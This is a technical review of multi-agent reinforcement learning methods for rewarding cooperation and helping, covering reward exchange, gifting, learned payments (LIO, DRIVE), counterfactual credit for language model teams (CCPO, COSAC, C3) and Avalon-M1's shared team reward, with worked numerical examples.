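In Clean Up, agents with a ratio of 0.5 earned almost twice as much as agents with a common reward. For seven agents, this ratio means s = 0.25, which also gave the highest average in the earlier Clean Up experiment. The standard deviations were 340 at a ratio of 0.5 and 410 at 0.75, so the difference between those two ratios is uncertain, but the gap to the common reward is much clearer.

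Guo and colleagues suggest that the agents did better because keeping some individual reward made credit assignment easier. They also name lazy agents as a drawback of common rewards, but their results provide little evidence that laziness about cleaning lowered the return. The agents cleaned about 110 river tiles with a common reward and 107 with the best level of exchange, so the lower return with a common reward probably comes from how they harvested, or from where and when they cleaned. The main experiments also used one network for all agents, which makes it harder for one agent to become permanently lazy while the others work.

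In Harvest, results improved as agents shared more of their reward, all the way to a common reward. One reason may be that a lazy agent does little damage there, since the group needs its members to leave apples alone. The result also differs from the earlier estimate for Commons Harvest, where keeping 29% was enough. The right amount of sharing seems to depend on details such as the map and how fast apples grow back, so an estimate from one version of a game may not hold for another.

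Gift Refinement is the closest to handing over a tool. Five agents collect tokens, which they can consume for 1 point each or give away. Giving tokens to another agent triples their number, and agents can do this twice with the same tokens. An agent that gives away a token gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 3, so by the threshold above, giving should benefit an agent once another agent's reward counts for more than a third as much as its own. Agents earned more at a ratio of 0.5 than without sharing, but far less than with a common reward.

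Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of especially strong incentives to free-ride. The delay is another possible explanation, because the giver benefits only when the recipient consumes the tokens. Suppose a gift brings the recipient three times the reward the giver gives up. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a ratio of 0.5, the gift no longer raises the giver's return if the recipient consumes it more than 40 steps later than the giver would have. The limit is 80 steps at a ratio of 0.75 and 109 steps with a common reward. Measuring how long recipients hold their tokens would show whether the agents at a ratio of 0.5 had too little incentive to give, or had enough and failed to learn that giving was worthwhile.

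## Letting agents pay each other for help

Under reward exchange, an agent that gives something away has to wait until the recipient earns a reward to share. The helper doesn't have to wait if the recipient can pay immediately. Unlike a tool, which changes what its new owner can do, a payment only adds to the reward of the agent that gets it, so that agent needs no skill to benefit.

Suppose a giver loses 0.1 by handing over a key, and the recipient immediately pays it 0.2. The giver gains 0.1 no matter when or whether the door opens. The harder problem is now getting the recipient to pay, because it already has the key and would do better in that episode by keeping the 0.2. Paying is worthwhile only if it makes the giver hand over the key more often in later episodes. If one payment raises the chance of a handover by 0.01 in every later episode, and each handover is worth 1 to the recipient,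 the recipient needs 20 episodes to recover the 0.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the return within a single episode, so it ignores this benefit.

The incentives also depend on where the payment comes from. If the 0.2 comes out of the payer's own reward, the payment doesn't change the group's total reward, and the payer has a reason not to waste it. If the program creates the 0.2, the payer loses nothing, and agents may earn more by paying each other than by doing the task.

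### Paying as an extra action

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added an action called *gifting* that lets agents pass reward to each other. They tested it on ten agents in a version of Harvest where stripped patches of apples don't grow back. An agent can fire a beam that removes others from the game for 25 time steps, or a gifting beam with the same range that divides 1 point equally among the agents it reaches.

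The study compared three payment rules. Under the *zero-sum* rule, the payer loses the point it gives. Under the *fixed budget* rule, each agent has 40 points per episode that it can give away but not keep. Under the *replenishable budget* rule, an agent gets 1 point to give away for every two apples it collects. Both budget rules add new reward to the game.

Agents without gifting ate the apples too quickly between roughly the 1,500th and the 3,500th training episode, and their returns collapsed. Returns fell just as far for agents with either kind of budget. The zero-sum agents' returns dipped only slightly, and these agents reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

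Rewarding good behaviour with gifts probably explains little of this, since the agents almost stopped gifting under all three rules. Lupu and Precup point to exploration instead. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, so zero-sum agents often gifted by accident and lost a point each time another agent was in range. They could avoid the loss by first removing nearby agents with the other beam, so they learned to aim it early. This gave them a head start on the strategy that all the groups eventually used to protect the apples, which was to keep the number of active agents down with that beam.

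Lupu and Precup believe that gifts also encouraged restraint, because zero-sum agents turned greedy more slowly when tested with both beams switched off. A useful control would take the point from the giver without passing it to another agent. If the agents still avoided the collapse, the giver's loss would be the cause, rather than the transfer to another agent.

### Gifts that disappear by the end of training

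The same doubt applies to *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), which studied zero-sum gifts in the Stag Hunt. Two agents simultaneously choose to hunt or forage. Foraging always earns 1 point. If both hunt, each earns 2 points, but an agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version. Hunting is therefore the better choice only if the partner hunts more than 75%, 87.5% or 91.7% of the time, respectively. With either action, an agent can also give its partner a gift, usually of 10 points.

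Wang and colleagues prove that no agent gives anything at an equilibrium of such a one-shot game. The partner chooses at the same time, so a gift can't influence its choice, and keeping the points is always better. Gifts can therefore matter only during training. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with all agents hunting.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (−2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
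| Medium risk (−6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (−10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts making hunting less risky. In the one-shot game this can't be right on average, because an agent receives its partner's gift whether it hunts or forages. The gift therefore raises the rewards for both choices equally.

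The giver's loss is a better explanation. If both agents hunt 80% of the time in the medium-risk game, hunting earns 0.4 on average and foraging earns 1, so a policy gradient makes hunting rarer. If each agent also adds a gift half the time, its average reward falls by 5 points. Both actions without a gift are then much better than average, with advantages of 4.88 for hunting and 5.48 for foraging. But the agent hunts four times as often as it forages, so hunting without a gift gets the larger total boost. By the time the gifts have faded, hunting may have passed the 87.5% threshold.

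This calculation applies to the paper's analysis with exact gradients. The agents in the table used deep Q-learning, where the timing of gifts might also affect what they learn. The ten-round game also differs, because each agent sees its partner's last action and can reward the partner for hunting.

### Learning what to pay

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) address the payer's delay in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. Their method, LIO, gives each agent a payment function in addition to its policy. This function is a neural network that sets a payment for each of the other agents, based on what the agent observes and what the others have just done.

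The main test is the Escape Room. In the two-agent version, an agent that leaves through the door earns 10 points, but the door opens only while the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever or walking to a closed door, and nothing for staying put. The best possible total is 9 points, but without payments the agent at the lever ends up with −1, so neither agent has a reason to pull it. If the agent that leaves gives the helper 2 points, it keeps 8 and the helper ends up with 1.

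LIO trains the payment function in four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its own reward plus any payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy by policy gradient, using this combined reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment function to increase its own reward from the game in the second episode, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

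The fourth step requires the payer to know how a different payment would have changed the second episode. If η stands for the parameters of the payment function, θ̂ for the helper's policy parameters after its update, and J for the payer's return in the second episode, the chain rule gives

∇_η J = (∇_η θ̂)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ J.

The first factor is how the payment affects the helper's update. The payer can calculate this because the payment is part of the return in the helper's policy gradient. The second factor is how the helper's new policy affects the payer's return. With several helpers, the payer calculates the product of the two factors for each helper and adds the results.

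In a one-step version of the Escape Room, suppose that agent 1 always walks to the door and agent 2 pulls the lever with probability p = 0.2. Agent 1 pays η for pulling, so agent 2 expects p(η − 1). If θ is the log-odds of pulling and the learning rate is 1, agent 2's update is

θ̂ = θ + p(1 − p)(η − 1) = θ + 0.16(η − 1).

At a payment of 1, agent 2 is indifferent, so its policy stays the same. Each additional point of payment raises θ̂ by 0.16. Agent 1 earns 10 if agent 2 pulls and −1 if it doesn't, which averages 11p − 1, where p is the probability that agent 2 pulls. This average rises by 11 × 0.16 = 1.76 per unit of θ̂, so an extra point of payment brings agent 1 about 0.16 × 1.76 = 0.28 in the next episode. Raising the payment is worthwhile because the extra point costs only 0.2 on average, as agent 1 pays only when agent 2 pulls.

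If agent 2 learns at a tenth of that rate, the benefit falls to 0.028 and no longer covers the cost. Agent 1 then learns to pay less, although a higher payment could earn it many more points over later episodes. LIO accounts for the effect of a payment on the helper's next update, but not on later ones.

Yang and colleagues had to limit the charge for payments for a similar reason, since a high charge drove payments to zero before either agent had learned what paying could achieve. LIO therefore makes paying easier to learn partly by reducing what the payer is charged. In Clean Up, they multiplied the charge by 0.0001, so a payment of 2 points counted as 0.0002. In the prisoner's dilemma, they left the charge out. In the Escape Room, they kept the full charge but trained it separately, at a tenth of the payment function's learning rate. None of these games applies the charge to the payer's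 ordinary policy.

### Results in the Escape Room and Clean Up

In 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9 points. Groups of three, where two agents have to pull the lever, came close to their best total of 8. Ordinary policy gradient agents had negative totals. Agents that could pay through an extra action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely. These agents bore the full cost of their payments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of anticipating the helper's learning update.

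A one-sided version gives better evidence about the delay. Only agent 1 can leave, and only agent 2, an ordinary policy gradient learner, can pull the lever. As agent 1, LIO quickly approached 9 points, while a policy gradient agent with a payment action failed. LOLA, which also anticipates its partner's next update, succeeded in 2 of 20 runs. Yang and colleagues also tried an agent 1 that kept its behaviour fixed over many of agent 2's episodes, then learned from its own average reward in test episodes. It learned to cooperate when agent 2 learned fast, though more slowly than LIO. An ordinary reinforcement learner can evidently learn to pay for help if it measures the result over enough of its partner's updates.

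LIO's incentives didn't always make helping worthwhile. In the one-sided game, agent 2's average reward stayed below zero, less than it would have earned by doing nothing. Yang and colleagues explain that once agent 2 was in the habit of pulling the lever, it explored too little to discover that staying put had become better, so it kept helping after the incentive had gone.

In Clean Up, pairs of LIO agents did almost as well as a centrally trained team on two small maps. One agent cleaned the river, and the other collected nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Partway through training, the function that set these rewards assigned much more to removing waste than to firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that it no longer distinguished the two because the agent's real partner had stopped missing.

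None of these tasks requires the payer to learn how to use a tool. If agent 1 could use the open door only one time in twenty, the benefit of an extra point of payment in the example would fall from 0.28 to 0.014, far below its cost of 0.2. A payment can compensate the helper even when the recipient lacks the skill to use the help, but a recipient that gains nothing from the help has no reason to offer one.

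### When rewards change size

A payment that is large enough today can become too small if the rewards in the game grow. This can happen when demand shifts, a sensor wears out or designers revise a task. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. The methods they tested included MATE, developed earlier by some of the same researchers, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value.

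In the prisoner's dilemma with tokens worth 1 point, each agent gets 2 extra points if both cooperate, so the tokens increase the total reward. If only one cooperates, 1 point moves from the defector to the cooperator. The table shows an agent's reward with tokens, first in the original game and then with all the game's own rewards tripled.

| | Cooperate, original | Defect, original | Cooperate, tripled | Defect, tripled |
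|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Partner defects | −2 | −2 | −8 | −6 |

In the original game, cooperating is never worse than defecting. After the rewards triple, cooperating is never better than defecting, and it is worse if the partner defects. Altmann and colleagues prove that no fixed token size works for every scale of rewards. A better learning algorithm wouldn't fix this failure, because it comes from the incentives.

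Learned payments can have the same weakness because designers limit their size. LIO's payments in the Escape Room can't exceed 2 points. If all the rewards there tripled, the helper would lose 3 points by pulling the lever, and even the highest payment would leave it with −1. Rescaling returns before each update, a common way to stabilize training, doesn't help because it leaves the ratio between payments and rewards unchanged, as Altmann and colleagues point out in a shorter version of the paper.

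DRIVE ties the size of each payment to the difference between the agents' rewards. An agent that does at least as well as its critic predicted reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent.

Suppose one agent defects and earns 0 while its partner cooperates and averages −3. The defector reports 0, and the partner replies with −3 − 0 = −3. This swaps their rewards, leaving the defector with −3 and the partner with 0. Defecting against a cooperator now earns −3, while cooperating with one earns −1. If all rewards triple, the transfer triples too. With two agents, the exchange only moves reward from one to the other. In larger groups it can increase the total reward, because several neighbours may each gain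 3 points while the defector loses 3 only once.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the prisoner's dilemma, in coin games with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. When rewards stayed constant, agents using MATE and DRIVE cooperated most in the coin games and Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise to five times their original size, a decay to about 2% of their original size, a jump to ten times their original size followed by smaller steps, and a shrinking oscillation.

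DRIVE cooperated about as much as before under the first three changes. Under the oscillation, its cooperation dipped briefly when rewards came close to zero, then recovered. MATE got much worse in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and sometimes cooperated less than agents without payments. LIO maintained its performance in the four-agent coin game but got worse in the others. Its payments in Harvest couldn't exceed 0.25 points, a quarter of an apple, so its results there may reflect this limit more than a weakness of learned payments in general. The limit can't be the cause when rewards shrink. In that case, the payment function probably adapts too slowly.

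DRIVE avoids the payer's credit problem because its agents don't decide whether to pay. The exchange is built into the training program, and the agents only have to learn from the resulting rewards. The exchange rule therefore has to suit the game. In the Escape Room, an agent that left with 10 points while its helper averaged −1 would swap rewards with the helper, so it would do better to stay put, and nobody would use the door. Altmann and colleagues prove their result for the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents face the same choice and the group does best if both cooperate. They didn't test a task in which one agent has to help and the other has to use the help.

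The method also depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. In the two-agent game, a defector that doesn't report its reward keeps it, so agents would have a reason not to report if they could choose whether to take part.

### Money and contracts

In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) propose virtual money, rather than reward, as payment between agents that delegate tasks to each other. Each agent's balance is part of the state that all agents observe, and it summarizes past help without changing the task reward.

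They illustrate the value of such a record with a two-step game. Agent A can give up 0.1 points to bring agent B 1 point, and B can then bring A 9 points without losing any itself. If B does so only when A has helped, A expects 8.9 points from helping, so it has a good reason to help. If B can't take the past into account, A's help doesn't affect what B does, so A keeps its 0.1 points. A balance could supply this information even to agents with no other memory. But money that isn't reward has no immediate value to a learner, so the benefit of helping is still delayed, and the helper has to discover that a higher balance will later buy help from others.

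Language model agents can agree on a payment before anyone acts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. The models consistently defected without such arrangements. In one condition, they could sign contracts that moved reward between them depending on what each did. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Under a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5 points, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

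The two most effective arrangements in the study were contracts and a mediator that acted for agents who delegated their decisions to it. A model that can read the contract can take into account the payment for each action before it chooses, so neither side has to learn the link between payment and help through repeated updates.

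## Removing one agent to measure its contribution: small teams of language models

With payments and contracts, the agents themselves decide what help is worth. A training program can instead estimate the value of one member's help by comparing the team's reward with what it would have been without that member. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies this idea to pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems. One model, the *Thinker*, writes some reasoning. The other, the *Solver*, reads the problem and the reasoning and gives the final answer. The reward depends only on that answer, so the Thinker's reasoning contributes to it only if the Solver uses it.

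The Thinker loses no reward by writing, and the reward arrives as soon as the Solver answers. If both models receive the same reward, both have an incentive to help the team. The remaining difficulty is agent credit assignment, which means determining how much each model contributed to the reward.

The main experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the team attempts each problem several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. In the baseline, both agents learn from the same advantage. If the Thinker writes nonsense, the Solver ignores it and answers correctly, and another attempt fails, the Thinker gets a positive advantage and learns to write more nonsense. If the Thinker writes sound reasoning and the Solver makes a slip at the end, the Thinker learns to avoid sound reasoning.

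### Difference rewards

The remedy comes from work at NASA on systems with many learning agents. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe rewards of the form

difference reward = team reward − team reward with this agent's action replaced by a fixed default.

They call this the "wonderful life utility". *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that the second term can stand for a world in which the agent "had never existed", as in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*.

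Suppose eight agents collect 43 apples, and would have collected 38 if one of them had stayed at home. That agent's difference reward is 5. The others' good or bad luck is part of both totals, so it cancels, which makes the reward less noisy. The second total doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any action that adds an apple to the team's total also adds one to the agent's reward.

Another version, the "aristocrat utility", uses as its second term the average team reward over all the actions the agent could have taken. COMA makes the same comparison with a learned critic. Tumer and Wolpert tested both versions on up to 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal was for the errors of the chosen devices to cancel. Agents that learned from the team reward improved slowly, and those that used the aristocrat utility did best.

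### Removing the Thinker

The method in the language model paper, CCPO, removes the Thinker by letting the Solver answer from the problem alone. The Thinker's raw credit is

Δ = team's result − Solver's result alone.

The program then turns Δ into an advantage in three steps:

1. It subtracts the running average of recent differences and divides by their standard deviation.
2. It applies the function tanh, which squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.
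3. It subtracts the average for this problem and divides by the standard deviation for this problem, as in GRPO.

Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture:

g × team's result + (1 − g) × Solver's result alone,

with both results normalized first. The weight g is 0.5 when the Thinker's messages have made no difference on average, and rises as they become more helpful.

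The table shows four attempts at one problem, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The differences are assumed to have a running average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For the Solver, both kinds of result have a running average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Attempt | Team | Solver alone | Δ | Both agents, shared reward | Thinker, CCPO | Solver, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
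| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The credit CCPO gives each message depends partly on the order of the Solver's solo answers, which is arbitrary. These answers are four separate tries at the same problem and don't depend on any of the messages. If the first two had come in the opposite order, the second message would have received the 1.41 and the first nothing. The credits therefore don't establish that the first message helped, the third did harm and the other two made no difference. In the apple example, the others' luck cancels because both totals contain the same luck. Here the Solver answers afresh, so the difference contains the luck of both its answers.

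The last normalization causes a further problem. Suppose the Solver alone is right all four times and the team is right three times. The differences are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so one of the Thinker's messages does harm and none helps. After the third step, the advantages are 0.58 for each of the first three messages and −1.73 for the last, the same as under the shared reward. The solo answers show how hard the problem is for the Solver, but GRPO already allows for this by comparing attempts at the same problem. As published, the formula therefore gives the Thinker no useful information beyond the shared reward, and it adds noise whenever the solo answers disagree.

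### Ratings by the agents themselves

The same paper proposes SEPO, which replaces the solo answers with ratings. After each attempt, both models rate their own contribution and their partner's on a fixed scale. An agent's score is a weighted average of its own rating and its partner's rating of it, and its weight w is its share of the two scores. A correct answer is worth +1 and a wrong one −1. The agent's reward is

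+1 + 0.2 × (w − average w) for a correct answer, and
−1 − 0.2 × (w − average w) for a wrong one,

where the average is over attempts at the same problem. If the ratings give the Thinker a weight of 0.7 and its average is 0.5, it receives 1.04 for a correct answer and −1.04 for a wrong one. The more important an agent seems to have been, the more credit or blame it gets.

The small factor is meant to keep the ratings from outweighing correctness, and it does when some attempts succeed and others fail. But when all four answers are correct, only the ratings differ between attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges differences of a few hundredths to the size of the usual gap between right and wrong answers. On problems the team reliably solves, the models would therefore learn mainly from their ratings of each other.

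### Small gains, mostly in the Solver

The researchers trained pairs of small open models on 7,500 problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a test of 500 similar problems. The last column gives the CCPO-trained Solver's score without the Thinker.

| Model in both roles | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, Thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
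| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | Not reported |

CCPO was ahead with all four models, but only by 5 to 11 problems out of 500, and each figure comes from a single training run. On four other tests, neither method was consistently ahead. With Qwen2.5 7B, for example, CCPO scored 45% on a set of competition problems, while the shared reward scored 57.5%. CCPO also used extra solo answers, so the two methods didn't use equal amounts of computation.

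With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the CCPO-trained Solver working alone slightly outperformed the whole team trained on the shared reward. Much of the gain with these two models may therefore come from a stronger Solver. That would fit the formulas, since CCPO gives the Solver credit for answering well alone, while the Thinker's credit is little more than a noisy version of the shared reward.

The results showed no clearer pattern with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single words or word fragments. For OLMo 3 7B, the shared reward and SEPO both reached 87.0% on MATH500, while CCPO reached 84.4%. In a team of two different models, all three methods scored within half a point of each other.

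### When credits don't add up to the reward

When the giver and the recipient are both necessary, measuring each agent's contribution by removing it produces credits that add up to more than the reward. Suppose a problem is too hard for the Solver alone, the Thinker can't give an answer, and together they earn a reward of 1. Removing either one loses the whole reward, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to 2. CCPO avoids this only because it never removes the Solver. Shapley values would give each agent 0.5.

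The opposite happens when agents duplicate each other's work. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so each gets zero credit. Shapley values handle this case better too. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses them for groups of language models that pool their findings. If the score is the share of true findings reported, two agents that report the same true finding each get half the credit for it.

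Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that the problem is unavoidable, because a single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group only if no agent affects what the others contribute. A gift from one agent to another always changes what the other contributes, so it breaks this condition.

This usually doesn't matter for learning, because each agent uses its credit only to compare its own actions. If the team earns 1 when the giver gives and 0 when it doesn't, a credit of 1 for giving correctly measures the effect of the giver's choice, whatever credit the recipient gets for its own part. Ben-Gal and Tong show that subtracting any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own output leaves its average policy gradient unchanged. Credit of this kind can therefore speed up learning only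 by reducing noise.

Double counting can protect the incentive to give. Even when a gift leaves the team better off, the giver's Shapley share of the benefit can be smaller than its loss. A removal credit includes the gift's whole benefit to the team, so the giver still gains more than it loses.

The total credit does matter when both agents give something up. If each loses 0.6 to earn a joint reward of 1, and each is credited with the full reward, each appears to gain 0.4 even though together they lose 0.2. The total also matters if the credits are real payments, because the team would have to pay out twice what it earned. An operator who used removal credits to decide which agents to keep could drop all of three duplicates, because removing any one of them changes nothing and so each gets zero credit.

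Duplicates can also slow down learning. While the other two agents answer correctly, the third learns nothing from its own successes or failures. Giving it no credit is accurate, since the team doesn't need it, but it then isn't trained for the cases in which its partners fail.

### Credit along a chain of agents

CCPO's shortcut depends on having a last agent that can work from the original problem. In a chain of five, the third agent may have nothing to work on if the second disappears. *COSAC* describes a method for longer chains that compares an agent's action with the alternatives it might have chosen, much like the aristocrat utility:

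credit = expected team reward after this action − expected team reward before the agent acts.

Both averages account for how later agents would respond. To estimate them without collecting new rewards, the program fits a simple model to the team's recent results. In this model, the team reward is the sum of one term for each agent's action. The program then samples the later agents' responses from their current policies and scores them with the fitted model.

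An agent's credit consists of its own term in the sum and the change it causes in later agents' terms. For a gift, the second part matters more, because handing over a key brings no reward until the recipient uses it. The giver's credit is therefore small while the recipient is untrained, as with COMA.

As in VDN, a sum of separate terms is a poor model when one agent's action is useful only in combination with another's. The researchers therefore also tested terms for pairs of actions, in a two-agent game where the reward depends only on the combination of the agents' choices. COSAC learned more slowly than agents with a shared reward when it used only separate terms, but faster when it also used pair terms. But the number of combinations grows quickly with team size.

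In two simulated assembly tasks, five agents act in turn, each choosing one of four positions. In the peg-board task, each agent places a peg in its own row, and the team reward is a weighted share of the pegs in the right holes. In the beam-loading task, each agent puts a weighted block on a shared beam, and the reward depends on how level the beam is at the end. The table shows the average team reward over 60 rounds of training.

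| Task | Placement | COSAC | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg-board | Exact | 0.944 | 0.892 |
| Peg-board | With random errors | 0.909 | 0.879 |
| Beam | Exact | 0.963 | 0.950 |
| Beam | With random errors | 0.950 | 0.927 |

These averages reflect faster learning more than better final results. On the peg-board, both methods reached similar final rewards, and on the beam with random errors the shared reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.980 against 0.977. The researchers tuned the training settings for COSAC and used the same settings for every method. Neither task involves a gift. The peg-board reward is a sum of separate contributions, so it suits the method perfectly. The beam comes closer to testing help, since an early agent can leave the later ones a load that is easier to balance.

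With language models, COSAC's largest reported gain was in programming. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer, all based on Qwen3 1.7B, worked on ten small tasks, and the reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. The reward averaged 0.948 over training with COSAC and 0.867 with a shared reward. But 81% of the difference came from a single task, converting degrees to radians, and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods reached the same final reward. In a second experiment, four smaller models answered science questions in turn and earned a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. The average was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with a shared reward.

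### Extra runs and unfamiliar situations

Each counterfactual takes computing time. With four attempts per problem, CCPO needs four extra answers from the Solver and four extra checks. COSAC needs no extra checks, but it must generate several imagined continuations for each agent and attempt.

Removal can also put the remaining agents in a situation they never trained for. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained three agents to describe the left, right and central parts of a chest X-ray and a fourth to combine their texts into a report. In one version, each regional agent's reward was the drop in the report's score when the fourth agent had to write it without that agent's text. This did worse than a shared reward on all seven quality measures, on both datasets. On one measure of clinical accuracy, for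 instance, it scored 0.518, compared with 0.556 for the shared reward. Baba and colleagues point out that the fourth agent never works with a missing region in normal use, so the drop partly measures how well it handles missing text.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, avoid the gap by replacing a message instead of deleting it. Their method, C3, returns to the point where the first agent wrote its message, samples two alternative messages, and has the second agent answer four times after each. If three of the four answers are right after message A and one of the four after message B, A's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and B's is −0.5. The second agent always has a message to read. Averaging over four answers also separates a good message from a lucky answer, which CCPO's solo runs can't do. C3 produces 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate attempts.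 It needs a record of everything the agents read, so it wouldn't work where an action changes something outside the record that the program can't restore.

On MATH500, agents trained with C3 scored 82.8% and agents trained with a shared reward scored 74.5%, averaged over five training runs. This is the largest gain for per-agent credit among these studies, but each message was limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the same model scored 88.5% before any training, so the C3 agents may have learned mainly to finish within the shorter limit. When trained with the longer limit, agents reached 89.5% with C3 and 89.0% with the shared reward before the shared-reward training collapsed.

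In theory, per-agent credit should help more in larger teams, because teammates add more noise to a shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on school mathematics problems, with a program that picks one of several agents' answers. With nine agents, removal credit led to faster learning than a shared reward and stayed stable at twice the learning rate. With three, they found no difference. In COSAC's simplest simulations, the shared reward was slightly better for two agents and clearly worse for ten. Even so, two projects from November 2026 train whole teams of language models without per-agent credit. *s³* (2026) compares eight complete team attempts at each problem, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) also gives every agent the same advantage.

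## One shared reward for up to nine language model agents: Avalon-M1

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues train a team of up to nine language model agents without estimating each agent's contribution. They call the approach *reinforcement learning from collective rewards*. A program adds up all the rewards the team earns on a task, and every token (a word or part of a word) written by any agent gets the same advantage.

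The coordinating agent, called the CEO, reads the task and decides how many specialists to hire, up to a limit that varies from zero to eight. It gives each specialist a role, and the specialists work in parallel, sometimes for hours. The agents share files, a message board and an archive of longer documents, and each can read everything its teammates have read or written. All of them run the same 120-billion-parameter model, so agents in different roles, such as a data engineer and a verifier, differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read since they started.

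Agents in such a team often help by sharing information, such as the cause of a bug. The giver keeps the information and loses only the time it takes to share it. The recipient can also see which teammate helped, whereas an agent that finds a key on the floor in the Manitokan task can't see who left it. These conditions make giving easier to learn than in the Manitokan task, but the episodes are much longer, sometimes millions of tokens.

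### The same advantage for every token

Sixteen separate teams attempt each task. As in GRPO, an attempt's advantage is how many standard deviations its total, undiscounted reward is above or below the average of the 16.

Suppose 16 teams each write a chess engine and pass 900 of 1,270 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 100. A team that passes 1,000 has an advantage of +1. Every agent on that team learns from the same +1, including the specialist that got castling to work, the one that had broken it an hour earlier, and the one that mostly reacted to posts with a thumbs-up.

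Unlike in an ordinary policy gradient, the signal also doesn't depend on the order of events. A message written after the team has passed its last test gets the same advantage as the work done to pass it.

GRPO can compare the 16 teams' totals because all the teams started with the same task. Comparing individual agents would be harder. GRPO normally compares several answers to the same prompt, but Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stronger Together* that prompts in a team differ by role and turn. By the second hour, no two specialists have read the same things.

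Agents get some individual feedback on mechanical mistakes. If an agent writes a tool call that the program can't read or that causes an error, a penalty applies to the tokens of that turn. But agents get no feedback on whether their own work helped the team.

### Why so coarse a signal can work

The shared advantage can reinforce a useful habit because the habit appears more often in good attempts than in bad ones, provided there are enough attempts to distinguish its effect from chance. A message that makes no difference appears about equally often in both, so its positive and negative advantages roughly cancel over many attempts.

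Suppose a kind of help raises a team's result by a tenth of a standard deviation and appears in a quarter of all attempts. At the start of training, each update uses 200 tasks with 16 attempts each, or 3,200 attempts. Of these, 800 contain the help and 2,400 don't, so the standard error of the difference between their average results is √(1/800 + 1/2,400), or about 0.04 standard deviations. The effect is about two and a half times the standard error, so a single update contains fairly clear evidence of it.

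This assumes that the help is equally useful in every environment. Training covers 147 environments, including software projects, betting markets and mathematical proofs. If the help is useful in only one of them, and the program samples all environments equally, each update contains about 22 relevant attempts. Collecting 3,200 would take 147 of the training run's 200 updates. Agents trained with a shared advantage should therefore learn general habits, such as checking a teammate's work, much sooner than habits that suit a single kind of task. Zarov and colleagues later increased the batch to as many as 900 tasks, or 14,400 attempts, but they still consider it small for such a noisy signal.

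Without discounting, early help keeps its full value even if the reward comes 1,000 turns later. Many of the tasks also reward partial progress, such as tests passed, money earned or points scored in a game. If only a finished chess engine earned a reward, all 16 teams might fail and get the same total. The program discards a group whose totals are all the same, so the model would learn nothing from those hours of work.

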